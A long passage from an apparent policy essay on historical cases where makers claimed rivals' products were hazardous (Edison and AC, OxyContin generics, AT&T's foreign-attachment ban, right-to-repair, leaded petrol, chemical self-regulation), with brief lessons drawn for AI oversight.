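The warnings still contained a good deal of truth. At the same voltage, alternating current of the kind used for lighting is more likely than direct current to disrupt the heart's rhythm. It also travelled through the streets at much higher voltages than Edison's current did. New York's overhead wires were densely tangled and often poorly insulated, and a high-voltage line that touched a telegraph wire could make it deadly too. John Feeks, a lineman, was killed this way in front of a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan in October 1889. But some high-voltage street lamps ran on direct current, and their wires could also kill. The main hazard was high voltage on badly maintained overhead wires, and the Edison side described it in the terms that best separated its product from Westinghouse's.

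No single authority settled the dispute. After Feeks's death, New York City began cutting down defective wires and pressed companies to put their lines underground, which addressed the hazard regardless of whose current the wires carried. Edison's side supported a Virginia bill to cap the voltage of electric lines, which would have barely affected its own low-voltage system while removing the main advantage of the competing one. The bill failed, and utilities and engineers kept choosing alternating current and made it safer with better insulation, grounding and wiring codes.

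In 1892 Edison General Electric merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which went on to sell alternating-current equipment on a large scale. If the technology had been as unmanageable as the Edison company's pamphlet suggested, the merger would not have made it safer. A more charitable reading is that the technology had improved and the firm had changed its mind. Either way, the company had been wrong to treat the danger as a permanent property of its competitor's product.

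### OxyContin and its generic copies

In the third case, the rival products were copies of the maker's own earlier product. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a painkiller containing the opioid oxycodone, in 1996. Because each tablet released its dose over 12 hours, it held 10 to 80 milligrams of oxycodone, compared with 2.5 to 10 in Percocet, another oxycodone product. Anyone who crushed the tablet could snort or inject the whole dose at once. Purdue had marketed the drug as less prone to abuse than other painkillers. In 2007 it pleaded guilty to misleading the public about the risk of addiction and agreed to pay about $600 million.

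In April 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a new version of Purdue's OxyContin tablet. It contains a polymer that makes it hard to crush and turns it into a gel when wet. Purdue stopped shipping the original on 5 August and shipped only the new version from 9 August, without public notice.

Purdue had a strong interest in what happened to the original. OxyContin had sales of more than $3 billion in 2010, and a patent on the original was due to expire on 16 April 2013. American law lets a generic manufacturer rely on the FDA's earlier approval of a brand-name drug, which spares it the cost of proving safety and effectiveness again. The manufacturer can't do this if the FDA finds that the brand-name drug left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons. Purdue had pushed for such a finding, according to *FDA Says It Won't Approve Any Non-Abuse-Resistant*, a report from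 RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

The FDA announced its finding on the day the patent was due to expire, as Karst (2013) pointed out in *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms*. Several parties had petitioned the agency to decide whether Purdue had withdrawn the original OxyContin for reasons other than safety or effectiveness (FDA, 2013, notice). The agency concluded that the two versions relieved pain equally well, but that the original was easier to abuse by certain routes, so its benefits "no longer outweigh its risks". In a short statement, the FDA (2013) said it would not accept or approve generics that relied on the original, which kept some competitors out of the market. *Purdue's NDA for OxyContin Formally Withdrawn*, from RAPS, explained that competitors could still apply in some cases through a more expensive procedure.

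The FDA did not grant every such request. Endo, another drug company, had also replaced its opioid Opana ER with a crush-resistant version and wanted the same ruling. The FDA's *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products Covered by New Drug* (2013) found that the original had not left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness, so its generics could stay. RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Decision Permitting Sale of Non-Abuse* suggested that the FDA may have decided this because it would otherwise have had to remove copies of Opana already on sale, though the agency had not given this reason. Four years later the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the new version, because people had moved from snorting it to injecting it, which had contributed to an HIV outbreak in Indiana.

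#### What happened to heroin deaths

Purdue's new tablet was meant to reduce misuse of OxyContin, and self-reported misuse fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, according to *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018). But heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people over the same period. In a small survey cited in the paper, a third of OxyContin users had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of this group had switched to heroin.

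Many other things changed around 2010, so a national trend is not enough to establish that the tablet caused the rise. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. If people who could no longer crush OxyContin were turning to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before the change, the share of people who misused it in a given year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Heroin deaths had little relation to those rates before 2010, but began to rise faster in the high-misuse states in the year after the new tablet appeared. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. That implies a difference of about 2.2 deaths per 100,000 between Illinois and Rhode Island, roughly twice the average heroin death rate before the effect began.

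The result held when the researchers left out Florida, which was closing down "pill mills" (clinics that prescribed opioids freely) at the time. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, and changes in heroin prices did not explain it.

Alpert and colleagues also estimated what would have happened without the new tablet. Heroin death rates rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013, but their model predicts a rise of only 21% in a state with no earlier OxyContin misuse. They concluded that the change caused as much as 80% of the increase, an estimate that has been widely repeated. No such state existed, so the figure extrapolates beyond the data and is better read as an upper estimate than as a measurement.

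Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They first estimated from the data when each national trend changed direction. Oxycodone prescriptions did so in August 2010, the month of the switch, and heroin deaths in September. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downward break at that time, which makes a general crackdown on opioids a less likely cause.

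They then sorted the states into four groups by whether oxycodone supply and heroin deaths were each above or below the median in 2008 and 2009. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states that were above the median on both. The monthly death rate in those states began to grow by an additional 0.0049 per 100,000 people each month, enough to double its earlier level of 0.083 in about a year and a half.

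The studies by Evans and colleagues and by Alpert and colleagues show at most that the new tablet did not detectably reduce total overdose deaths in its first few years. Evans and colleagues state in their summary that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented, but their test shows only that they could not rule out one-for-one replacement. In three of their four groups of states, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the change, while in states high on both measures they grew slightly faster. Alpert and colleagues found no net fall in overdose deaths, but their data were too noisy to estimate the total effect precisely.

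The long-term effects could be better or worse than the short-term ones. The American Economic Association quoted Alpert as cautioning that the new tablet might reduce the number of people who start abusing opioids, which would bring benefits later. But *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) found that over a longer period the reformulation stimulated illicit drug markets to grow and evolve.

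Both studies measure the effects of Purdue's switch in 2010, not of the FDA's ruling in 2013. Heroin deaths were already climbing when the agency kept generic copies of the original off the market. If cheap crushable tablets had returned that year, some people might have gone back to them from heroin, and others might have started abusing opioids for the first time. We can't tell from either study which effect would have been larger.

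#### The advisers' review in 2020

The FDA had required Purdue to study how the new tablet performed in the real world. In September 2020, it asked two advisory committees whether the results, together with published research, showed a meaningful reduction in abuse, misuse and overdose. The committees also discussed the wider effect on public health, according to the agenda for the FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020).

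The four studies, as described by the medical news service MDedge, had mixed results. The first used about 67,000 assessments of people in or entering addiction treatment, and found that injecting and snorting of OxyContin fell by up to 52% relative to comparison drugs. In the second, calls to poison centres about intentional exposure to OxyContin fell by up to 28%, but the FDA could not tell whether the tablet or other trends were responsible. The third, of people entering methadone clinics and other treatment programmes, found a reduction in abuse of up to 27%, which the agency considered mixed evidence. The fourth used insurance claims from nearly a million patients and found no sign that the new tablet had changed the rate of overdoses.

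The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the tablet had meaningfully reduced abuse by injection and snorting. Only two thought it had reduced OxyContin abuse overall, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses. The new design did nothing to stop people from swallowing several tablets at once.

Purdue had some evidence on its side. Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020) reported that Purdue told the committees overdoses had fallen among patients prescribed OxyContin alone, and that FDA staff agreed but replied that few patients took it without other opioids. Purdue's data also showed that prescribing and illegal trafficking of OxyContin had fallen since the switch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020), panel members thought it impossible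 to separate the tablet's effect from the effects of police action against pill mills and the arrival of heroin and fentanyl. The fall in prescribing suggests that the switch may have cost Purdue some sales, which makes it harder to dismiss the switch as purely commercial.

The safety label may have given doctors a false sense of security, as some of the advisers feared, and led them to prescribe the drug more freely. The FDA's briefing papers included a survey of 320 health professionals who prescribed opioids. Nearly half wrongly believed that "abuse-deterrent" tablets were less addictive or that studies had proved they reduced abuse by mouth, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021). Its publisher, the consumer group Public Citizen, had testified against Purdue's case.

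### A real hazard and a doubtful remedy

The FDA and the economists could both be right about OxyContin, because the FDA compared how easily the old and new tablets could be abused, while the economists studied what happened to people after the new one replaced the old. A maker's safety claim is usually about the product, but the public cares about what happens to people. A safer product may not make the public safer if people have other options, as people addicted to opioids did, or if the competing product can itself become safer, as high-pressure boilers and alternating current did.

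In all three cases the danger was real, but that did not establish that the accuser's own product was the remedy. The cases do not support a stronger rule, such as that a maker's remedy never works. Edison's low-voltage current was less dangerous to touch, and Purdue's tablet probably did reduce injecting and snorting. The cases also cannot show how often alarms of this kind are accurate. People remember these disputes partly because boilers, wires and opioids killed so many, and a false alarm about a harmless competitor would have left less of a record.

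## What happened when outsiders were admitted despite the maker's warnings?

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) barred customers from connecting any equipment but its own to its telephone lines. It warned that other firms' equipment could damage the network and injure people. Between 1956 and 1978, courts and regulators overruled AT&T in stages and allowed other manufacturers' equipment onto the network. The telephone network is therefore one of the few cases that show what happened after a maker lost exclusive control.

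### The ban on "foreign attachments"

Before 1956 AT&T controlled long-distance service, as well as local service in areas with more than 80% of the country's telephones. After Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired, it also kept its monopoly on telephones themselves by cutting off customers who attached anyone else's equipment, according to the Second Circuit's *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a federal appeals ruling that reviews the whole dispute. Tran, in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (2019), traces this ban to subscriber contracts from as early as 1899. From 1913 it also appeared in AT&T's tariffs, the published terms on which a regulated company offers its service.

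AT&T had engineering reasons for the ban, because every telephone sends electrical signals into a network that other people share. The company described four hazards to the court:

- Faulty equipment could put a dangerous voltage on the line and shock customers or telephone workers.
- A badly grounded line could pick up noise and other people's conversations.
- Too strong a signal could leak into neighbouring lines, an effect called crosstalk.
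- Faulty control signals, which tell the exchange what number to connect, could cause wrong numbers, false busy signals and incorrect bills.

AT&T argued that faults minor enough for one customer to tolerate could together spoil the service for everybody else. This is a serious argument, since someone who buys a cheap telephone has little reason to care about crosstalk on a neighbour's line.

AT&T also argued that because it was responsible for the telephone system, it needed absolute control over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part. It said that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and that outside suppliers would resist any improvement to the network that made their products obsolete. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, recorded these arguments in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone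 Service* (1968).

### A plastic cup and a radio link

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. About 40,000 were in use in early 1950, or one for every 850 Bell telephones. AT&T told customers to remove the cup or risk losing their service, and some distributors stopped selling it after AT&T contacted them. As Tran shows, the cup's small manufacturer brought the case, in a complaint to the FCC in December 1948, although popular accounts say that AT&T sued the manufacturer.

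AT&T argued that the cup distorted speech, so anyone in the country might get a "lousy telephone call" from somebody using one, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*. The FCC did not decide until December 1955. It found that the cup did not physically impair AT&T's facilities, but upheld the ban because the cup made speech somewhat harder to understand.

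A federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 1956. Judge David Bazelon observed that AT&T did not object if customers muffled their voices by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which had the same result and affected only the two people on the call. The court held that subscribers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". That test depended on whether a device harmed anyone else, regardless of who had made it.

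The FCC then ordered AT&T to permit the Hush-A-Phone and any other device that did not injure its workers, its facilities or the public. AT&T read the order narrowly, and its new tariff still prohibited devices that connected directly to the network by electrical means or joined its lines to any other communications system.

The second restriction applied to the Carterfone, which a Texan inventor, Thomas Carter, began selling in 1959 to people such as oil-rig workers who had radios but no telephone line. An operator at a radio base station placed an ordinary telephone handset in the device's cradle. The Carterfone switched the radio to transmit when the person on the telephone spoke and back to receive when they stopped. It had no direct electrical connection to the telephone network. AT&T nevertheless threatened to suspend service to people who used it. Carter sued, and the court sent the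 case to the FCC.

An FCC hearing examiner found only one trivial incident involving the Carterfone and recommended allowing it, but he would have kept the general ban on such devices because he feared serious harm to the network. In June 1968 the FCC struck down the ban itself, since it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. The FCC considered it irrelevant that AT&T might not have known the Carterfone was harmless, because the company had barred the device without regard to its effects. Telephone companies could still block harmful equipment and set technical standards for the rest. If they improved the network, they could revise the standards, and owners of outdated devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them.

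The FCC thus accepted that outside equipment could be dangerous but rejected exclusion as the remedy, and it invited AT&T to write the standards.

### The protective device

Under AT&T's new tariffs, which took effect on 1 January 1969, customers could connect their own equipment only through a "protective connecting arrangement" that AT&T supplied, installed and charged for. AT&T also reserved the signalling function, which in an ordinary telephone meant the dial. The FCC let the tariffs take effect but said it was not approving them.

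The protective device that AT&T required for customer-owned telephones cost about $6 a month, nearly five times the roughly $1.25 rent for a home telephone from AT&T. Litton, a manufacturer that competed with AT&T to sell office telephone systems, estimated that the requirement added 18 to 35% to the cost of small systems and 8 to 20% to the cost of larger switchboards. Litton also described two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of switchboard. AT&T required the device at the hotel that bought its switchboard directly from the manufacturer but not at the hotel that leased its switchboard from AT&T, although the electrical hazard should have been the same at both.

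AT&T had respectable reasons for its choice. An internal review group feared that the company would face antitrust trouble if it set and enforced standards for its competitors. The group also thought that good equipment could threaten the network as much as bad equipment if it was badly installed or maintained. But an AT&T task force had already rejected the idea of a protective device in early 1968, calling it "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to people who wanted their own equipment. The task force doubted that the device would provide full protection, and recommended technical approval of all equipment instead.

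The FCC had planned a series of informal engineering conferences to settle the technical questions, but by August 1969 it had not held any. The Justice Department asked for a formal investigation. The FCC refused in *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions in A.T. & T. Tariff* (1969), saying that conferences might well be quicker. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented, arguing that delay in authorising competition helps regulated companies, which can use the time to catch up with the innovator.

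### What the engineers found

The FCC had meanwhile asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. The academy's panel included engineers from AT&T and its research arm, Bell Laboratories, as well as people from equipment manufacturers and large telephone users. The academy's report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), supported AT&T's position that uncontrolled connection would harm the network and that its limits on signals had a sound technical basis.

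The panel also found that the hazards, and the protections against them, could be specified clearly enough for people of normal technical competence to act on. It concluded that AT&T's devices could protect the network, and so could a programme of standards with properly enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. The panel left the choice between them to others because it depended on economic and social questions.

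This finding weakened AT&T's case for exclusivity more than a finding of no danger would have, because new evidence can overturn a finding of no danger. If competent engineers can write down what makes a telephone safe to connect, then any manufacturer can build one and an inspector can check it. AT&T later said the report had favoured the protective devices, on the grounds that a public regulator rather than a private company should run a certification programme. That is a good argument against certification by AT&T, but the FCC could answer it by running the programme itself.

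### AT&T's evidence of harm

In 1973 AT&T told the FCC that, on private lines between cities, the rate of trouble reports was at least 50% higher for links with at least one customer-owned terminal than for links with only telephone-company terminals. On ordinary lines the rate was more than 25% higher. Another survey found that 8.5% of customers with their own data equipment were sending signals above the permitted power. For one type of connection, 18% of customer-owned terminals broke the protection rules by a substantial margin.

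As the Second Circuit noted, these data concerned effects on the network, not their causes. A trouble report shows that something went wrong on a line, but not that the customer's terminal was responsible or that anyone else's service suffered. Companies that bought their own terminals may also have used their lines more heavily, or complained more readily, than those that rented. The figures on signal power are better evidence, because excess power can cause crosstalk. But they show customers exceeding a technical limit, which a standard and a test are designed to catch.

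State regulators also looked for harm. They worried about losing revenue, because profits from equipment and long-distance calls helped keep local telephone rates low. After studying 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment, they announced in April 1973 that this equipment had clearly reduced the quality of service. Five weeks later, the FCC reviewed the data and reported that the data did not show a statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

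AT&T's own staff knew the evidence of harm was weak. An internal report from 1971, under the heading "A Credibility Gap Exists", said telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm" although some outside equipment had been connected for a long time. Another, in 1972, recommended dropping the protective device. AT&T's chairman, John deButts, instead announced in September 1973 that the company would oppose certification. AT&T told the FCC that some effects could not be measured, because crosstalk and wrong numbers can be observed only around the time they happen. That is a fair point about any single fault, but AT&T ran the network and handled the complaints, so it was better placed than anyone to find a pattern.

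Some outside products did have real defects. Phonemate, an answering machine manufacturer, wanted to connect a model that ran on four batteries, and the FCC assumed that four batteries could not hurt the network. But the machine had a design fault that could cause harm in some circumstances. Phonemate and AT&T agreed that AT&T would supply protective circuitry for Phonemate to build into every machine. A California Supreme Court opinion describes alleged defects in another product, the Phonemaster 1040. Some models had a power supply that nobody had tested for high voltage, and in two cases the installation was faulty. According to the assessment quoted in the opinion, the Phonemaster needed AT&T-style protective devices, but only until a certification programme was in place.

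Litton left the market in 1974 and sued. A jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith, and in 1983 the Second Circuit upheld damages of about $92 million, which antitrust law tripled. The verdict needs some caution as historical evidence, because many of the internal documents come from Litton's brief and the appeal judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton. AT&T pointed out that several state commissions had supported its protective devices, and that Litton had product problems and a bribery scandal. But AT&T conceded that it had no "statistically meaningful" data on harm for the period when it was defending the devices.

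### How registration worked

In autumn 1975, the FCC ruled that customers could connect equipment directly if it met a published standard. Manufacturers registered each model after showing that it met technical limits designed to prevent the four kinds of harm AT&T had described. The procedures and specifications ran to 112 pages. Manufacturers who did not want to register could still sell equipment for use with AT&T's protective device.

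The rules applied to telephone companies too, though the FCC exempted almost all equipment they already had in use. AT&T's own telephones had needed no outside approval under the old ban, but new models now had to meet the same limits as competitors' telephones, and customers did not have to rely on either company's assurances.

Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court. In the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the majority upheld it and said the challengers were trying to preserve the telephone companies' "private lawmaking authority over independent manufacturers". Judge Widener dissented, mainly because of the expense. AT&T's companies expected registration to cost them $94 million in the first year, and an association of state regulators estimated that freer connection would cost consumers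 $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. Widener did not vouch for these figures but thought the FCC should have examined them before acting, because households might pay higher rates. He also saw no safety reason to register AT&T's equipment, which had been connected to the network for about a hundred years. But without a common test, nobody could know whether AT&T's equipment was safer than its competitors'.

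The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 1977, which cleared the way for direct connection. At first, office systems and switchboards needed built-in protective circuitry, but in April 1978 the FCC dropped that requirement for properly registered and installed equipment. In one more attempt to keep part of the market for the telephone companies, the chairman of United Telecommunications proposed that every basic single-line service include one telephone owned and maintained by the telephone company, partly for safety. The FCC rejected the idea in August 1978.

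Opening the network brought new telephones, answering machines and, most importantly, modems, which let computers exchange data over telephone lines. Evidence of the harm AT&T had predicted is much harder to find. The Second Circuit wrote in 1983 that nobody had ever proved actual harm from competitors' equipment, either to the FCC or at the Litton trial. In 2000 the FCC proposed reducing the government's role in approving equipment, while still aiming to prevent harm to the network. In its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001), the FCC then gave private bodies responsibility for writing standards and approving products. A count of network faults before and after 1977 would be better evidence, but the FCC would have had little reason to relax its own checks if it had been seeing regular damage from registered telephones.

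### Who may repair a product

Many manufacturers make a similar argument about repair. They reserve spare parts, manuals and diagnostic software for their own technicians or authorised dealers, saying that others might injure themselves or leave a product unsafe. "Right to repair" campaigners want owners and independent shops to have the same access.

In May 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, examined manufacturers' arguments for restricting repairs in a report to Congress called *Nixing the Fix*. Manufacturers had warned, among other things, that lithium-ion batteries can catch fire if damaged during a repair. This does happen. In 2011 an iPhone began to smoke aboard an Australian airliner, and investigators found that a screw misplaced during an earlier repair had punctured its battery. But such a case does not show that independent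 repairers make more mistakes than authorised ones, and the FTC wrote that manufacturers had given no factual support for their claim that authorised repairers were more careful. Overall, it found "scant evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions".

The stakes are higher with medical devices, since a badly repaired ventilator or infusion pump can kill a patient. Congress asked the FDA to study the servicing of such devices, and in May 2018 the agency reported that the available evidence was not enough to show a widespread public health problem that would justify new regulation. It found that many manufacturers and many independent firms did safe, high-quality work, and that the health system depended on the independent firms. Most of the complaints that blamed injuries and deaths on poor servicing actually concerned "remanufacturing", which means changing a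 device in a way that significantly alters its performance or safety.

The FDA stopped short of finding that independent servicing is as safe as the manufacturers' own. Manufacturers had to report injuries linked to their devices, but the agency did not hold independent servicers to the same duty, so some failures may have gone unrecorded.

In the most prominent recent court case, the FTC and two states sued Deere, which makes John Deere tractors, in January 2025. They alleged that Deere gave its only fully functional repair software to authorised dealers, forcing farmers to use those dealers for some repairs and to pay more. Deere denied breaking the law. Deere and other manufacturers have long warned that wider access to tractor software could let people disable safety features and emissions controls. In a 2023 agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation, Deere had promised farmers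 and independent shops access to repair tools, but not help in overriding safety features or emissions controls.

In June 2025 a federal judge refused to end the FTC's case early, though the FTC had not yet proved its allegations. Part of the emissions argument weakened in February 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency advised that the Clean Air Act allows people to override emissions controls temporarily to repair equipment.

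The FDA's distinction between servicing and remanufacturing is also useful for tractors. An independent mechanic who replaces a faulty sensor restores the machine to its approved condition, while an authorised dealer who disables a safety interlock does not. A rule against disabling interlocks would address the hazard regardless of who did the work.

### The makers' best reply

AT&T warned that uncontrolled connection of outside equipment would harm the telephone network, and the National Academy of Sciences agreed, but the United States never tested this prediction on a large scale. For several years, most outside equipment connected through AT&T's protective devices, which registration rules then replaced. Harm may have stayed low because these precautions worked, so it would be wrong to conclude that the danger was imaginary, as it would have been with the dangers Edison and Purdue warned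 about.

Some evidence comes from equipment that had neither safeguard. The FCC found that various users had long connected competitors' equipment without a protective device, and that nobody had demonstrated any harm to the network. But AT&T's tariffs allowed such connections at military installations and in remote or hazardous places, where the users may have been more skilled than an ordinary household. Their experience doesn't show what would have happened if millions of people had plugged in untested telephones.

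Even if the precautions did prevent serious harm, that would justify having a standard, not letting AT&T alone make telephones. To defend that restriction, AT&T would have needed evidence that equipment meeting the standard was still more dangerous when a competitor made it, and it never produced any. Similarly, in the repair dispute, manufacturers have shown that repairs can go wrong but not that their own technicians are safer than others with the same parts and instructions.

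This solution suited telephones unusually well because engineers could measure voltage and signal power before a product went on sale, most faults did limited damage, and the telephone company could disconnect a device that caused problems. Standards are harder to rely on if nobody knows what to measure, or if a product cannot be withdrawn after release, as with open-weight AI models. In those conditions, a maker has a stronger argument for keeping outsiders' products off the market until a reliable test exists, but the same argument applies to its own.

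## What happened when makers were trusted to control their own hazards?

The telephone network could open safely because engineers knew how to test a telephone. When no such test exists, or a regulator lacks the staff to do the testing, governments have often left makers largely in control of their own hazards, on the grounds that they understand them best. The people behind leaded petrol, industrial chemicals, the Boeing 737 MAX, nuclear power and genetically engineered bacteria knew more about their work than almost anyone else. The results ranged from decades of mass poisoning to one of the better safety records in heavy industry. Much of the difference depended on who could check what the makers knew and what a careless maker stood to lose.

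### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel detonates unevenly in the cylinder. The additive made more powerful engines possible, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. General Motors helped create the company that sold it, which was named Ethyl and left the word "lead" out of its advertising.

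Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), report that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably linger on busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but another objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked the makers whether they had considered public health, Midgley replied that they had given it "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data.

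The companies expected the public to distrust a study they did themselves, so General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to do it instead. At first the Bureau agreed only to keep its progress out of the newspapers, but by August 1924 Ethyl had asked to see every paper before publication for "comment, criticism, and approval", and the Bureau accepted.

That October, tetraethyl lead poisoned most of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil processing plant in New Jersey. Five died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its experiments had found no danger to the public from exhaust fumes. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol anyway. The *New York Times* later discovered more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at a DuPont plant, where workers had named one building "the House of the Butterflies"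 after the insects their poisoned colleagues imagined.

The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales that month. Midgley blamed the deaths on careless workers. Another industry speaker called the additive an "apparent gift of God", and according to *Ethyl lead gas history*, executives falsely claimed there was no alternative. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, thought nobody should sell such a substance until its makers had proved it harmless.

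Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised Ethyl, promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual hazard, but he said they should not discard so useful a product because of opinions. This put the burden of proof on critics, and most public health officials at the conference also wanted proof of harm before a ban. But the industry went on to control most of the research that could have supplied that proof, as Nriagu (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*.

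A committee of seven experts had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol and others who did not. Its report to the Surgeon General, *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), found "no good grounds" for a ban at present, provided that regulations controlled how companies distributed and used the fuel. The report also warned that heavier use over a longer time might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep studying the fuel. The Public Health Service instead left further research to the industry, as Kehoe recommended.

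Kehoe became director of a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lead industry built it, financed most of his research and paid all but one dollar of his annual salary. He also worked on making the factories safer, which Ethyl had good reason to want because factory deaths made headlines and everyone could see who was responsible. Lead from exhaust pipes harmed people slowly, and doctors could rarely connect a child's illness with a particular company.

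Kehoe held that lead was a natural part of the human body and did no harm below a certain level. He had measured typical lead levels and assumed they were natural. An outsider using a different method exposed the mistake in 1965, 40 years after the conference. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had come to the subject by dating rocks, estimated that the typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead.

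The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in 1973. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting it as newly hired officials, when most published studies still favoured the industry. The EPA decided that the law did not require "irrefutable evidence of harm", which reversed Kehoe's rule. Industry witnesses warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one small, old refinery did, supposedly because of the lead rules. Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young American children with high blood lead levels fell by 98%, though limits on lead in paint and food cans also helped. Scientists now agree with *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* that no level of lead is safe.

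Ethyl lost about 13 months of sales, from May 1925 to June 1926, and then sold leaded petrol for about half a century. Nriagu quotes the historian Alan Loeb, who observed that Kehoe's rule protected the company either way. If lead proved harmless, Ethyl kept its business, and if it proved harmful, the public had already suffered the harm.

### Chemical plants after Bhopal

Unlike Ethyl, which had only promised to respond to evidence, the American chemical industry bound itself to a set of rules. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to join.

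The programme included more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and reported its own progress. The pollution code, for example, set a goal of "ongoing reduction" in waste but did not specify an amount, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. One board member of the association described its approach to slow members as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

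King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked by comparing members with non-members. They could do this because the government had required manufacturers to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

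Some chemicals are far more toxic than others, so King and Lenox weighted each pound released according to the size of spill that triggered an official emergency response for that chemical. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

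Large firms, firms with well-known names, and firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their branch of the industry. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. Non-members' annual rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, compared with only about two points higher for members.

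The gap in relative improvement was no longer significant in a stricter test that controlled for permanent differences between firms. That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little power to detect an effect. King and Lenox therefore called the finding of slower improvement "weakly supported", but they were more confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster. They also acknowledged that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so pollution was falling with or without the programme.

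By the time of the study, the association had never expelled a company for breaking the code. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of an industry but know enough to judge it. Evaluators embedded at AI companies would be informed outsiders in this sense.

Later research found worse results for pollution but better results for accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies that expect trouble may be more likely to join the programme, so the economists separated the effect of joining from the reasons for it by using factors such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with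 similar plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of that decline.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, produced an estimate less than a quarter as large. Both estimates show a reduction, but its size is uncertain.

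The two results may differ because of who bears the harm. An explosion injures a company's own workers, destroys its equipment and stops production, so the company gains from advice on preventing one. Routine emissions mostly harm people outside the company. Ethyl had likewise dealt with the danger inside its factories but neglected the danger outside them.

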